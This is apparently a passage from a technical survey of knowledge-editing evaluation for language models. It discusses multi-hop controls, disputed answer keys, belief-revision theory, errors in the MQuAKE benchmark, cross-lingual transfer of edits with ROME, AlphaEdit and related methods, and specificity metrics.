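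This stricter filter may remove some questions that the model does answer by reasoning. Yao and colleagues took questions that Llama-3-8B could answer with the first relation missing, and edited the first fact with AlphaEdit. In about 65% of cases the model then gave the new multi-hop answer, which a fixed association between the first and last entity could not produce. The model may have inferred the missing relation. On Zhong and colleagues' chains, AlphaEdit succeeded only 10.1% of the time. The two sets of questions differ, but the contrast suggests that an edit spreads much better where the model already connects the facts easily.

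### Controls for a multi-hop test

Asking the multi-step question before the edit, and scoring it against the original answer, is a useful start, but it tests a different second step. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, the model needs to know that Paris is in France before the edit and that Rome is in Italy after it. A closer control keeps the new bridge entity, Rome, but starts from an unedited fact, for example by asking which country the Colosseum's city is in. If the model fails on that question, its failure on the tower question is little evidence about the edit. Researchers should ask the control question both before and after the edit, because the edit may have damaged the second step.

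The table shows what three explanations predict if the model already answers "Rome" to the direct question about the tower.

| Explanation | Country of the Colosseum's city, immediate answer | Country of the tower's city, immediate answer | Country of the tower's city, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing reasoning step | Wrong | Wrong | Italy |
| Recall answer that other questions don't use | Italy | France or a stray answer | France or a stray answer |
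| Shortcut from the tower to France | Italy | France | Italy |

The Colosseum question also has a shortcut, because the Colosseum and Italy often occur together, so a less famous building in Rome would be better. A question that the model still gets wrong when the prompt includes the new fact is also unsuitable for testing the edit. The same controls would help with Fermi estimates, which are rough multi-step calculations that researchers use to test models after SDF.

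Questions that use the edited fact in the second hop need a separate comparison. If the edit changed weights in early layers, the model may be unable to use it by the time it reaches the second hop, even when it would recall the edited fact if it wrote out its reasoning. Averaging first-hop and second-hop edits into one portability score mixes this problem with other causes of failure.

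## Who decides which other facts should change?

Even when a model can combine two facts, someone has to decide which answer to the combined question is right after an edit. A benchmark's answer key is therefore based on assumptions about which other facts depend on the edited one. If those assumptions are wrong, a model can lose marks for a reasonable answer.

### Answer keys from Wikidata

Most answer keys come from Wikidata. Cohen and colleagues wrote the rules for RippleEdits by hand, whereas Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, derived theirs from patterns in the database. They sampled up to 10,000 linked pairs of entities for a relation and counted which other paths often join such pairs. People often have the nationality of the country they were born in, so the path from a person through a birthplace to a country became a rule for nationality. This gave 3,120 candidate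 rules, and a language model then judged which of them hold generally. For UniEdit, Chen and colleagues built chains that avoid intermediate steps with several possible answers.

A frequent path between facts doesn't hold in every case. Many people are citizens of a country they weren't born in, so a new birthplace at most makes a new nationality likely. Cohen and colleagues open with a similar example, in which Lionel Messi changes clubs and his country of residence may change too.

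Changing one family relation doesn't always determine how the others should change. Suppose an edit makes Alice and Carol siblings. Dong and colleagues point out that Alice's father could then become Carol's, or Carol's could become Alice's, depending on who adopted whom. Only one of these changes can happen, and the edit doesn't specify which. If they are half-siblings, neither father needs to change. If the answer key accepts only one of these outcomes, the others are marked wrong even though they are consistent with the edit.

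Random false edits can also make it unclear which other facts should change. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, Bill Gates's new spouse is Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina, a sixteenth-century Italian noblewoman. Their sampling ensures only that the new object is of the right type, here a person who can be someone's spouse. Her birthplace is the same however one imagines the marriage, but whether Gates's wife is alive depends on whether one imagines her living today or him living in the sixteenth century.

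The model's connecting facts may also differ from Wikidata's. If an edit gives someone a new university, and the model places that university in a different city from Wikidata, the model can correctly infer from its own facts where the person studied and still be marked wrong. Cohen and colleagues' filter removes many such cases. Dong and colleagues propose dropping the question, rewriting the answer key using the model's own connecting fact, or stating the connecting fact in the question.

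Before the test, their editing method uses the rules to derive the facts that should change, queries the model for any missing names, and edits everything together. On RippleEdits' popular entities, logical generalization rose from between 17% and 24% to between 56% and 66%, depending on the model and editor. But the method edits these consequences directly, so the higher score doesn't show that editing one fact changes another. Some of the remaining errors may come from derived edits that failed, but others probably arise because the mined rules and the handwritten ones differ on what should change, although both come from Wikidata.

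### Problems from the theory of belief revision

Philosophers have long studied how a rational agent should revise its beliefs. In the AGM theory, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985, beliefs are sentences in a formal language, and the agent knows all their logical consequences. When a new sentence contradicts old ones, the agent restores consistency by giving up the least explanatory and informative beliefs. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) note in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that no single standard for choosing those beliefs is accepted. For example, if Harry Potter moves to Ilvermorny, logic alone doesn't determine whether he leaves Gryffindor or Gryffindor leaves Hogwarts.

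AGM treats belief as all or nothing, while Bayesian theories give each belief a probability and update it on evidence. Hase and colleagues take Bayesian theories as their gold standard and list twelve open problems for editing, several of which directly affect the answer key.

One difficulty in deciding which other facts should change is that the answer depends on background beliefs. The raven paradox is an example. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black. The strength of this evidence depends on how many objects remain unseen. If the apple was the last one, and every raven so far was black, then all ravens are black. If billions remain, the apple is very weak evidence. Two rational agents can therefore draw different conclusions from the same observation, and a researcher can't call a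 model's conclusion irrational without knowing what else the model believes.

An edit can also fit many possible worlds. If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the world most similar to ours, but it is often unclear which one that is. Hase and colleagues stress that ordinary edits raise the same problem. Almost any edit that only denies a fact leaves open what replaces it. For example, if the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, he could live in many other places.

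Edits also lack context. A person who hears that the Space Needle is in London can ask who says so and what they mean, but an editing method receives only a prompt and a target answer. If an edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the right answer to where it was built is still Paris if engineers moved it last year, but Rome if they built it there in 1889. The missing source matters too, because a model should arguably resist a false claim from an untrustworthy person, while editing tests expect it to accept every claim.

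Finally, many consequences are only probable, and annotators can't reliably label them. Suppose biologists discover a species and a model is updated with the fact that it is a vertebrate. Annotators would then have to estimate how likely the species is to be venomous. Most people don't know, experts may disagree, and people are often poor at putting numbers on their uncertainty. If half the annotators give a high probability and half a low one, the average matches neither group's estimate.

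Some facts are too vague to edit cleanly. CounterFact gives Tom Hanks's profession as "actor", although a Google search lists 13 professions for him. If an edit changes his profession to "chemist", it isn't clear whether "actor" should still count as correct.

### Is there one believer to edit?

Asking which other facts should change assumes that the model has beliefs to revise. Hase and colleagues consider two alternatives. On one view, a language model simulates the many people who wrote its training text, and beliefs belong only to the writer it is simulating at the moment. An edit doesn't specify whose belief it changes, so the new fact might appear in one context and not in another. On the other view, a model is like a database, which has no goal of consistency, and the people who filled it are responsible for any contradictions.

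Training with human feedback complicates both views, because it rewards a model for being truthful and, to some extent, for not contradicting itself. Hase and colleagues think such a model could have beliefs of its own, but nobody knows how much this training helps produce them. When an edit fails to spread to related facts, the cause could be the editing method, a general inability to keep beliefs consistent, or the model's imitation of its training text.

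They also doubt that a model learns how to revise beliefs, because predicting the next word of a fixed training text doesn't require updating on new information. Models in finetuning sometimes learn more from sources that have proved reliable, which is some evidence against this view. Even if a model revises its beliefs, a researcher might measure the wrong expression of them. A model can convey 80% confidence that Beyoncé's last album is *Cowboy Carter* by giving that title a probability of 0.8, or by writing "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it" with a probability of 1.

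In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) distinguish norms of coherence from norms for updating on evidence, and this distinction supports part of the test. Norms for updating don't yet apply to many models, because it isn't clear what would count as evidence for them. Norms of coherence concern only the model's present state, so they can apply even if an editor overwrote its weights. But they apply only if the model aims at truthfulness, which is doubtful for a model such as GPT-J that wasn't trained to do so.

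A recall question measures one entry if the model is a database, or what one author would say if the model simulates authors. Whichever is true, the answer doesn't reveal a single belief that guides the others, and a low portability score would lead one to suspect the same.

### A world with a known answer key

Hase and colleagues then built a small artificial world in which they could calculate the right answers. They took facts covering ten relations from Wikidata and paired the relations so that one property makes another more likely. For example, a person's university affects their likely occupation, and their birthplace affects their likely citizenship.

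The researchers used these facts to generate a corpus of 204 million tokens in a simple formal language, with sentences such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". The corpus is deliberately noisy, with ten sentences for each subject and relation, of which at least six name the same object. If one fact depends on another, the program draws the dependent fact's object from the distribution in Wikidata, such as the occupations of people from the same university. Other sentences call statements true or false or join them with "and", "or" and "not". The researchers trained an 83-million-parameter transformer (the usual architecture for language models) from scratch on this corpus, and it memorized more than 90% of the 100,000 facts.

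They fitted a Bayesian model to the same corpus, mostly by counting. With $n_o$ sentences naming object $o$, $N$ sentences in all for that subject and relation, and $K$ possible objects,

$$p(o\mid s,r)=\frac{1+n_o}{K+N}.$$

Suppose there are only two universities, and eight of ten sentences say Arthur Green went to Harvard and two say Yale. The probability of Harvard is then 9/12, or 0.75. For a dependent property such as occupation, the model averages over the possible universities:

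$$p(o_d\mid s,r_d)=\sum_{o_u}p(o_d\mid r_d,r_u,o_u)\;p(o_u\mid s,r_u).$$

Here $u$ is the influencing property and $d$ is the property that depends on it. If 10% of people from Harvard and 60% of people from Yale are politicians, the probability that Green is a politician is 0.225.

The researchers represent an edit as a batch of new sentences just large enough to give the new object a probability of at least 0.95. In this example, that takes 168 more sentences for Yale, which raise the probability that Green is a politician to 0.575. The researchers made the same edit to the transformer by finetuning, with a weight change much like ROME's, and compared the result with the Bayesian model. They generated 5,000 test cases, and the table covers those in which the most likely value of the dependent property should change. Agreement is the share of cases in which the transformer gives the Bayesian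 model's top answer, and error is the average gap between the two models' probabilities.

| Question about | Agreement before | Agreement after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| The dependent property of the same subject | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| The edited relation, another subject | 91% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| The dependent relation, another subject | 98% | 98% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

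In one test case, the edit changes where Grace Stone Coates studied from "scions" to San Salvador University. The transformer learns this but doesn't change her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, as it should. It also doesn't start to classify the statement that she studied at San Salvador University as true.

The 1% figure is less damning than it looks because it depends on a debatable feature of the Bayesian model. The model's formula for a dependent property, such as a person's occupation, leaves out what the corpus says directly about that property. The transformer's training data presumably included at least six statements that Coates was a Hollywood producer. Someone who had read all of them needn't change their mind about her occupation on learning that she went to a different university. The Bayesian model's answer changes because Hase and colleagues built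 in the assumption that, in this world, university alone determines the probabilities of each occupation. They acknowledge that the model has access to the causal structure and that other Bayesian models are possible. So even here, which other facts should change depends on background beliefs.

The researchers also report no control test of whether the unedited transformer could guess a person's occupation when its training data included that person's university but not their occupation. If it had memorized occupations one by one, it never learned the dependency of occupation on university that the edit was supposed to use.

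The logical tests need less theory about which other facts should change. A model's probability for an object should match its probability of calling the corresponding statement true. Across all edits, the average gap between these probabilities grew from 0.40 to 0.52. For "not", the error was 0.22 before the edits and 0.23 after, so the transformer already had this fault. The scores for "and" and "or" are harder to use because their formulas multiply the probabilities of two statements, which is correct only if the statements are independent.

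### Errors in MQuAKE's key

Some benchmarks have answer keys that are wrong even by the benchmark's own rules. *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) audited MQuAKE, the multi-hop benchmark by Zhong, Wu and colleagues. The table lists the errors found in the 3,000 chains that most studies use.

| Error | Example | Chains affected |
|---|---|---|
| Two edited chains clash | One edit makes Black Speech the official language of Helsinki, but another chain's key keeps Finnish | 998 with all chains edited, 265 with 1,000, 14 with 100, none with one |
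| An edited chain clashes with an unedited one | Kamal Haasan becomes a US citizen, but an unedited chain's key keeps India | 2,013 with 100 chains edited |
| The question omits a link | "What religion is Albert Mohler associated with?" should ask about his employer | 672 |
| Edits contradict each other | Nintendo and Fiat both make the Ford Mustang | 3 |
| Duplicates | The same chain appears twice | 4 |

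The audit's main finding is that up to 33% or 76% of the questions and answers are corrupt, depending on the part of the benchmark. The 33% are the 998 chains that conflict when a researcher makes all the edits together. The 76% come from the part on real changes over time, where 100 edits conflict with 1,421 of 1,868 chains. But those 1,421 chains are unedited, and most studies don't score unedited chains, so we can infer little about published results from the larger figure.

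Zhong, Lu and colleagues measured the effect of each correction with their own method, GWalk, which stores edits outside the model and looks them up one step at a time. With all 3,000 chains edited, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 39.6% on the original key and 71.5% on the corrected one. Removing only the clashes between edited chains raised the score to 71.4%. With 1,000 chains edited, the same correction added 32.6 points, although the 265 clashing chains can account for at most 26.5 points. The corrected set may therefore also be easier in some other way.

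The audit gives little evidence that the corrections change rankings, since it compares only two methods on both the original and corrected versions, using Vicuna-7B. With 1,000 chains edited, MeLLo, the method from the original MQuAKE paper, went from 14.4% to 14.6%, and GWalk from 36.1% to 57.4%. On the real changes, MeLLo rose from 30.8% to 44.4%, and GWalk from 46.4% to 54.9%. GWalk stayed ahead in both cases, but correcting the answer key widened its lead from 21.7 to 42.8 percentage points in the first and narrowed it from 15.6 to 10.5 in the second.

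The audit tests weight editors only with at least 100 edited chains, on a separate set without clashes. ROME scored below 1% there and MEND between 7% and 13%. ROME was not designed for so many edits, so its score may mostly reflect damage to the model. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025), which appeared months after the audit, still names the original 3,000 chains as its test set.

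### Narrower tests and fuller descriptions

One reply to these problems is to test only strict logical consequences, so that no annotator has to estimate a probability. For example, if the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and Rome is in Italy, then the tower is in Italy. But an edit that puts the tower in Rome doesn't determine its country by itself, because a model could consistently answer that Rome and the tower are both in France. It would be a contradiction to answer that the tower is in Rome, that Rome is in Italy, and that the tower is not in Italy. A researcher can ask all three questions and count such contradictions without deciding which answer should have changed.

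Testing only strict consequences leaves out the probable ones, which make up much of a belief's effect on other beliefs. Someone who learns that a friend has moved to Rome will expect the friend to learn Italian, although this doesn't strictly follow. Strict consequences are also easy to list in advance, so an editing method can write them into the model one by one, as ChainEdit does.

Another reply is to describe the altered world at length, as researchers do in SDF. A document can explain that engineers dismantled the tower in Paris and rebuilt it in Rome, which removes the ambiguity about its history. But whoever writes the document then decides what follows from the edit. Questions about the consequences it states partly test memory, and the correct answers to questions about other consequences remain uncertain. The model has also learned a whole story, so the test no longer isolates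 one fact.

### Which low scores still count

A model's own answers can partly replace the disputed answer key. The in-context results of Cohen and colleagues showed that the model itself treats most of the expected answers as following from the new fact, whatever its background beliefs. Zhong, Lu and colleagues report a similar comparison on RippleEdits for the chat version of Llama-2-7B. The table gives accuracy in percent on questions that combine the edit with one other fact.

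| Edits | ROME, edit first | In-context, edit first | ROME, edit second | In-context, edit second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular entities | 37.4 | 85.1 | 16.2 | 67.6 |
| Recent facts | 47.8 | 74.8 | 50.0 | 85.0 |
| Random entities | 35.5 | 73.8 | 49.5 | 80.3 |

In-context editing leads by 27 to 51 points, a gap that is hard to attribute to the key. The comparison isn't exact, because the benchmark's filter can keep different edits for each method. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that between 18 and 99 of 100 edits passed the filter, depending on the condition, and warns against comparing the scores directly. Small samples may also explain some extreme results, such as the score of exactly zero that *SUIT* (2025) reports for three editors when the edit is the second step.

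MQuAKE's faults don't fully explain its low scores for single chains either. Zhong, Wu and colleagues made each chain's edits separately for GPT-J, so clashes between chains can't have affected those scores, but the omitted links could have. Mohler heads a Baptist seminary, so the faulty question gets the right answer before an edit to his employer and probably the wrong one after. Two versions of their paper give slightly different scores. In the version with the higher ones, the unedited model answered 43.4% of the questions correctly and the model edited with ROME 7.6%. Even if the unedited model answered all 672 faulty questions correctly and the edited one answered none, the unedited model would still have scored 27% on the other 2,328 and the edited one 10%. That leaves a smaller gap, although it may still reflect trouble with combining facts.

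The safest evidence comes from questions that can be scored without assuming which other facts should change. If a model completes a sentence with "Rome" and then calls the completed sentence false, its answers conflict regardless of what else should have changed. Three results are much weaker evidence because they depend on a contested choice about what should change: the logical generalization scores for family relations, the MQuAKE results with thousands of simultaneous edits, and the 1% from the artificial world.

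## Does an edit made in one language show up in another?

A translated question about an edited fact has a clear correct answer, because nobody has to decide what else the edit should have changed. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the right answer to a Chinese question about the tower's city is the Chinese name for Rome. Translation also changes the method much more than rewording within English does. Two English versions of a question usually share the subject's name, which is where locate-and-edit methods apply the edit, while the Chinese version shares almost no tokens with either. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, agreement between the English and Chinese answers is therefore closer to validity than to reliability.

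### Scoring an edit across languages

Suppose a researcher makes an edit in language A and asks about it in language B. If $T_B$ translates a question or an answer into B, cross-lingual efficacy is

$$\text{efficacy}_{A\to B} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f_i(T_B(x_i)) = T_B(o_i^*)\big]$$

The other three scores change in the same way, with every question and answer in language B.

Wang, Haddow and Birch (2023), in *Retrieval-augmented Multilingual Knowledge Editing*, give an example in which a Spanish edit moves Henning Löhlein's birthplace from Bonn to Munich. The English tests are:

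- efficacy: "Which city was the birthplace of Henning Löhlein?" should now get "Munich"
- paraphrase score: a reworded English question should also get "Munich"
- portability: the German state he was born in should now be Bavaria
- specificity: the lead singer of the band Collective Soul should still be Ed Roland.

The edit never uses the English question, so cross-lingual efficacy is already a kind of paraphrase score. Cross-lingual efficacy and the paraphrase score are usually within a few points of each other.

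### Early results in twelve languages

*Cross-Lingual Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing* (Khandelwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) mentions an early framework by Xu and colleagues for editing several languages together. Another early work is Bi-ZsRE, an English–Chinese version of zsRE. Wang and colleagues extended the Chinese data to twelve languages, mostly with Google Translate. Their test set, MzsRE, has 743 false edits. Before editing, Llama 2 7B gave the new answer at most 1.2% of the time in any language.

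The table shows the percentage of questions for which the edited model's answer exactly matched the expected one. "From English" means the edit was in English and the question was in the other language, and "into English" means the reverse. When the edit and the question were both in English, ROME scored 68.9% and IKE, the in-context method, scored 100%.

| Other language | ROME, from English | ROME, into English | IKE, from English | IKE, into English |
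|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 16.0 | 37.6 | 51.5 | 55.5 |
| Spanish | 12.3 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 40.2 |
| Turkish | 1.2 | 3.9 | 39.4 | 40.3 |
| Russian | 0.1 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 52.4 |
| Chinese | 1.2 | 0.9 | 6.4 | 20.5 |

IKE's results for Russian show how a low score can result from trouble writing the answer rather than from a missing fact. With the new fact in the prompt in Russian, the model answered more than half of the English questions correctly, so it could read the Russian fact. With the fact in English and the question in Russian, it almost never produced the exact Russian answer, but its F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlap with the expected answer, was 56%, so many answers were partly right. ROME failed in both directions, so trouble writing Russian can't fully explain its results.

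F1 gives partial credit, which can make a failed edit look better than it is. ROME's English edits had an F1 score of 11.2% in Chinese, but SERAC scored 10.0% there without getting a single answer exactly right. ROME's exact-match portability was zero in every language, including English, so that measure can't show whether language made a difference.

Wang and colleagues also built an editor, ReMaKE, that keeps the new facts in a list outside the model. A trained classifier finds the fact that matches a question in another language, and ReMaKE adds it to the prompt along with examples in both languages. This raised exact matches to 62.6% for English edits tested in Russian, and to 82.9% for Russian edits tested in English. Thai remained difficult, at 32.4% and 49.3%.

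### Training a model to use edits from another language

*Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents X-KDE, a method that also gives the model the new fact when someone asks a question. The method first finetunes the model on examples that pair an edit in one language with a question and answer in another. A second round of training rewards answers in the language of the question over flawed ones, such as answers in the language of the edit.

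The table gives F1 scores in percent for Llama-2-7B-chat on Bi-ZsRE. LTE is an earlier method that also trains a model to follow edits in its prompt.

| Method | English to Chinese, efficacy | English to Chinese, portability | Chinese to English, efficacy | Chinese to English, portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 49.9 | 51.8 | 44.1 | 52.7 |
| MEMIT | 52.1 | 52.2 | 45.4 | 54.7 |
| IKE | 67.8 | 59.0 | 65.9 | 63.1 |
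| LTE | 76.9 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 62.6 |
| X-KDE | 94.8 | 77.4 | 93.5 | 65.6 |

ROME and MEMIT seem to succeed about half the time, but an unedited model would probably score close to that. In Gu and colleagues' tests on English zsRE questions, an unedited model did almost as well, and on data very similar to Wu and colleagues', ROME's exact-match score from English to Chinese was only 1.2%. Wu and colleagues' main results don't include a score for the unedited model, so we can't tell from the table how much of the 50% comes from the edits.

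X-KDE's gains over LTE are larger and harder to dismiss. But for edits made in Chinese and tested in English, it raises efficacy by 29 points and portability by only 3, so training improved the model's ability to repeat an edited fact in another language much more than its ability to reason from it there. On MzsRE, efficacy for English edits was between 86% and 93% in all eleven other languages, and slightly higher in Thai than in German. The edited facts were supplied in the prompt, so these results don't show that a model's weights can store a fact once for use in all languages.

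### Multi-hop questions about foreign-language edits

Khandelwal and colleagues translated one edit in each MQuAKE chain into German, Spanish, Chinese, Russian, Hindi, Bengali and Swahili, and kept the questions in English. Llama 2 7B correctly answered an average of 2.3% of the multi-hop questions after ROME edits to 100 chains and 4.2% after MEMIT edits, across edits in these languages and English. These scores are little evidence about whether edits transfer between languages, because ROME and MEMIT also do badly on English chains when there are many edits.

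Methods that store edits outside the model give a clearer comparison. With one of these, MeLLo-CL, a model splits the question into parts and looks up each part in the store. Accuracy was about 20% for edits in languages with Latin script and about 11% for edits in other languages. It was higher for Swahili than for Chinese, Russian and Hindi, although far less text is available in Swahili. In a sample of 30 questions per language, 63% of the answers were correct with English edits and 33% with Hindi edits. For this method, most of the language gap comes from the search for the edit. In 60% of the Hindi cases, MeLLo-CL retrieved the wrong fact and did not detect the mistake.

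### How far a weight edit moves the answer

Edits to a model's weights can fail to carry over to another language even though they don't depend on search. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studied ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, using translated facts from zsRE and CounterFact. An edit counted as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. When AlphaEdit edited CounterFact facts in English, the edits succeeded in 97% of cases when tested in English, 90% in German, 59% in Hindi, 54% in Urdu and 58% in Chinese.

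A model with no preference between the two names would score about 50% without any edit, so the last three figures don't mean that half the edits carried over. How far the edit shifted the balance between the two answers is more informative. For AlphaEdit on Llama, the table gives the average rise in the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new answer's probability to the old one's.

| Edit made in | English question | German question | Hindi question | Urdu question | Chinese question |
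|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.86 | 4.63 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| German | 1.21 | 2.08 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Hindi | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Urdu | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Chinese | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.19 |

An English edit multiplies the ratio by about 2,600 in English and 100 in German, but by less than 1.4 in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese, so almost none of the apparent success in those three languages comes from the edit. Edits made directly in those languages are also weak, multiplying the ratio by only 2 to 3.3. The apparently poor transfer is therefore partly due to the editor barely working in these languages.

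### Two ways for an edit to miss

Verma and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an edit made in one language might fail in another. The edit may barely change the model's internal representation of the translated question, or it may shift that representation in a different direction from an edit made in the second language.

Their analysis starts from the recipe for locate-and-edit methods, in which the matrix $W$ has to turn the subject's vector $k$ into a target output $m$. An English edit must therefore add the change $d_1 = m_1 - Wk_1$. ROME changes the matrix by

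$$\Delta = d_1\,\frac{k_1^\top C^{-1}}{k_1^\top C^{-1}k_1},$$

where $C$ summarizes the vectors that usually enter the matrix, so that the edit disturbs other text as little as possible. In the English sentence, this adds exactly $d_1$. If the Hindi sentence produces a different vector, $k_2$, the edit adds only

$$\Delta k_2 = \alpha\, d_1, \qquad \alpha = \frac{k_1^\top C^{-1}k_2}{k_1^\top C^{-1}k_1}.$$

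$\alpha$ measures how much of the English change carries over to the Hindi sentence, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none.

To measure the direction, the researchers also prepared a Hindi edit of the same fact, which gives the change $d_2$ that a native edit would add. They split $d_2$ into a part along the English change and a part at right angles to it, $d_2 = \gamma d_1 + d_\perp$. The squared distance between what the Hindi sentence gets and what a native edit would give it is then

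$$\frac{\|d_2-\alpha d_1\|^2}{\|d_1\|^2} = (\gamma-\alpha)^2 + \frac{\|d_\perp\|^2}{\|d_1\|^2}.$$

No value of $\alpha$ can reduce the last term, because the English edit contains nothing in that direction.

For ROME at layer 20 of Llama's 32 layers, $\alpha$ was 0.21 in German, 0.09 in Chinese and about 0.02 in Hindi and Urdu. The length of $d_\perp$ relative to $d_1$ was between 0.88 and 0.97. From these averages, the formula gives $d_\perp$ a share of roughly 93% to 96% of the squared distance. Even with the best of seven layers chosen separately for each of 82 facts, the relative length of $d_\perp$ was still between 0.77 and 0.80. The researchers also trained three kinds of predictor to estimate the native change from the English one, and none explained more than 3.6% of the native change's variation at layer 20.

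These measurements have two weaknesses. First, ROME worked badly at this layer even in English, where the new answer became more likely than the old one in only 51% of CounterFact cases, far below its usual efficacy. Second, the native change is only the one that gradient descent found, and a different vector might produce the same answer.

In a control on 21 facts, the relative length of the part at right angles was 0.72 even for an English rewording. It was 0.83 for both an English sentence with the relation reversed and a German translation, and between 0.92 and 1.03 for Urdu, Hindi and Chinese. Many edits still work after rewording in English, so a large mismatch in direction doesn't by itself stop an edit from working. The size of the full gap also correlated only weakly with lost effectiveness (rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.22).

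### What aligning the languages changed

Verma and colleagues then trained the models to represent translations of the same fact more similarly. The training used zsRE facts and rewarded the model when its internal vector for an English subject was closer to the vector for the subject's translation than to the vectors for other facts. The table shows the effect on later ROME edits made to Llama in English, using CounterFact. Each cell gives the value before and after this training.

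| Question language | Share that arrives ($\alpha$) | Relative length at right angles | New answer more probable, % | Rise in log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 → 0.86 | 0.91 → 0.86 | 72.6 → 61.2 | 0.38 → 1.18 |
| Hindi | 0.03 → 0.62 | 0.90 → 0.95 | 49.6 → 50.2 | −0.02 → 0.00 |
| Urdu | 0.02 → 0.52 | 0.88 → 0.94 | 46.7 → 59.2 | −0.03 → 0.06 |
| Chinese | 0.09 → 0.58 | 0.97 → 0.96 | 33.6 → 39.5 | −0.20 → −0.15 |

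After alignment, much more of the English change reaches the other languages, but in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese it still barely shifts the ratio between the two answers. This is better evidence for a problem of direction than the geometry alone. The 12-point gain in Urdu probably doesn't come from better transfer, because the edit multiplies the ratio by only about 1.06. Alignment may have changed which answer the model preferred before the edit.

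The formula also suggests that alignment went too far. The distance is smallest when $\alpha$ equals $\gamma$, but after alignment $\alpha$ was greater than $\gamma$ in all four languages, where $\gamma$ was between 0.22 and 0.49.

Alignment didn't reliably help other editors or models either. AlphaEdit's success on Llama rose by one point in German but fell by more than six points in each of the other three languages. On Gemma, ROME did worse in 14 of 15 combinations of language and layer. Alignment also lowered Llama's accuracy by 4 to 8 points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

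### Do unedited models share facts between languages?

If a model stores an ordinary fact separately in English and Hindi, an edit made in English should change only the English copy. The model's failure to give the edited answer in Hindi would then be accurate evidence of how it stores its knowledge.

The evidence is mixed. Verma and colleagues cite 2025 work by Ifergan and colleagues, which found that consistent answers in two languages don't necessarily come from a shared representation, and that edits transfer better between languages with the same script. They also cite a 2025 study by Fierro and colleagues, in which representations of the subject and relation seemed largely transferable between languages. A model could therefore recognize the same question in two languages but retrieve the answer from partly separate places. An edit made in one language might then not change the answer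 in the other, even if the two answers matched before the edit.

Wu and colleagues report scores that allow a rough comparison of unedited Llama-2-7B-chat in English and Chinese. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, its F1 score was 19.4% in English and zero on a Chinese version. Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain a score of exactly zero. On a commonsense test with five options per question, the model scored 64.2% in English and 4.7% in Chinese. Guessing would score about 20%, so the model probably often failed to answer in the required form. After X-KDE training, its Chinese scores rose to 14.1% on Natural Questions and 45.1% on the commonsense test. Some of X-KDE's success with edits may likewise come from learning how to answer in Chinese.

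These scores are totals for each language, so they don't show how often the model gives the same answer to the same question in different languages. A fair test needs that number as a baseline. Suppose an unedited model gives the same answer in English and Hindi for 60 of 100 ordinary facts. If 55 of 100 successful English edits also appear in Hindi, edited facts carry over almost as well as ordinary ones. If only 5 do, the edited facts are more closely tied to English than the model's other knowledge. Without the baseline, ROME's near-zero scores in Chinese show that the edit didn't carry over, but not that an ordinary fact would have carried over.

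### Separating the script and the name from the fact

The results for Swahili suggest that script matters when a method has to search for an edit. For weight edits, a shared script isn't enough to carry the edit into another language. Turkish and German both use the Latin alphabet, but ROME's English edits appeared in Turkish only 1.2% of the time, compared with 16.0% in German.

Hindi and Urdu are closely related in everyday speech but use different scripts. On Llama, a Hindi ROME edit raised the log ratio by 0.73 in Hindi and only 0.07 in Urdu. An Urdu edit raised it by 1.12 in Urdu and 0.08 in Hindi. By contrast, a German edit raised it by 1.30 in German and 0.88 in English. This suggests that ROME's edits depend heavily on the written form of the name. AlphaEdit's Hindi edits, however, had almost as much effect in Urdu as in Hindi, so script doesn't limit every editor in the same way.

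The spelling of the new object's name causes a separate problem. An English edit pushes the model towards the word "Rome", while a Hindi question calls for the Hindi spelling. If the model answers a Hindi question with "Rome" in Latin letters, it fails the test even though it has the fact. Researchers could accept the answer in either script, or ask in Hindi whether the tower is in Rome, which requires no name in the answer. They could also check beforehand that the model recognizes the subject's Hindi name and can write the object's. If the model passes those checks but still places the tower in Paris when asked in Hindi, spelling is no longer a plausible explanation, and the English recall question measured something that doesn't carry over to the model's Hindi answers.

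## Are unrelated facts left alone, and how hard is that test?

A model that answered "Rome" to every question would pass every test that asks for the new object, whatever the wording or language. To detect such a model, researchers also need questions whose answers the edit should not change. An edit's measured specificity depends on how researchers score these answers and, even more, on which facts they ask about.

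### Agreement or accuracy

The specificity formula given earlier measures agreement with the unedited model, while other studies measure accuracy, the share of unrelated questions that the edited model answers correctly. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) defines locality on zsRE as accuracy. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 unrelated questions correctly, and an edit makes ten of the correct answers wrong and ten of the wrong answers correct. Accuracy is still 40%, but agreement is at most 80%.

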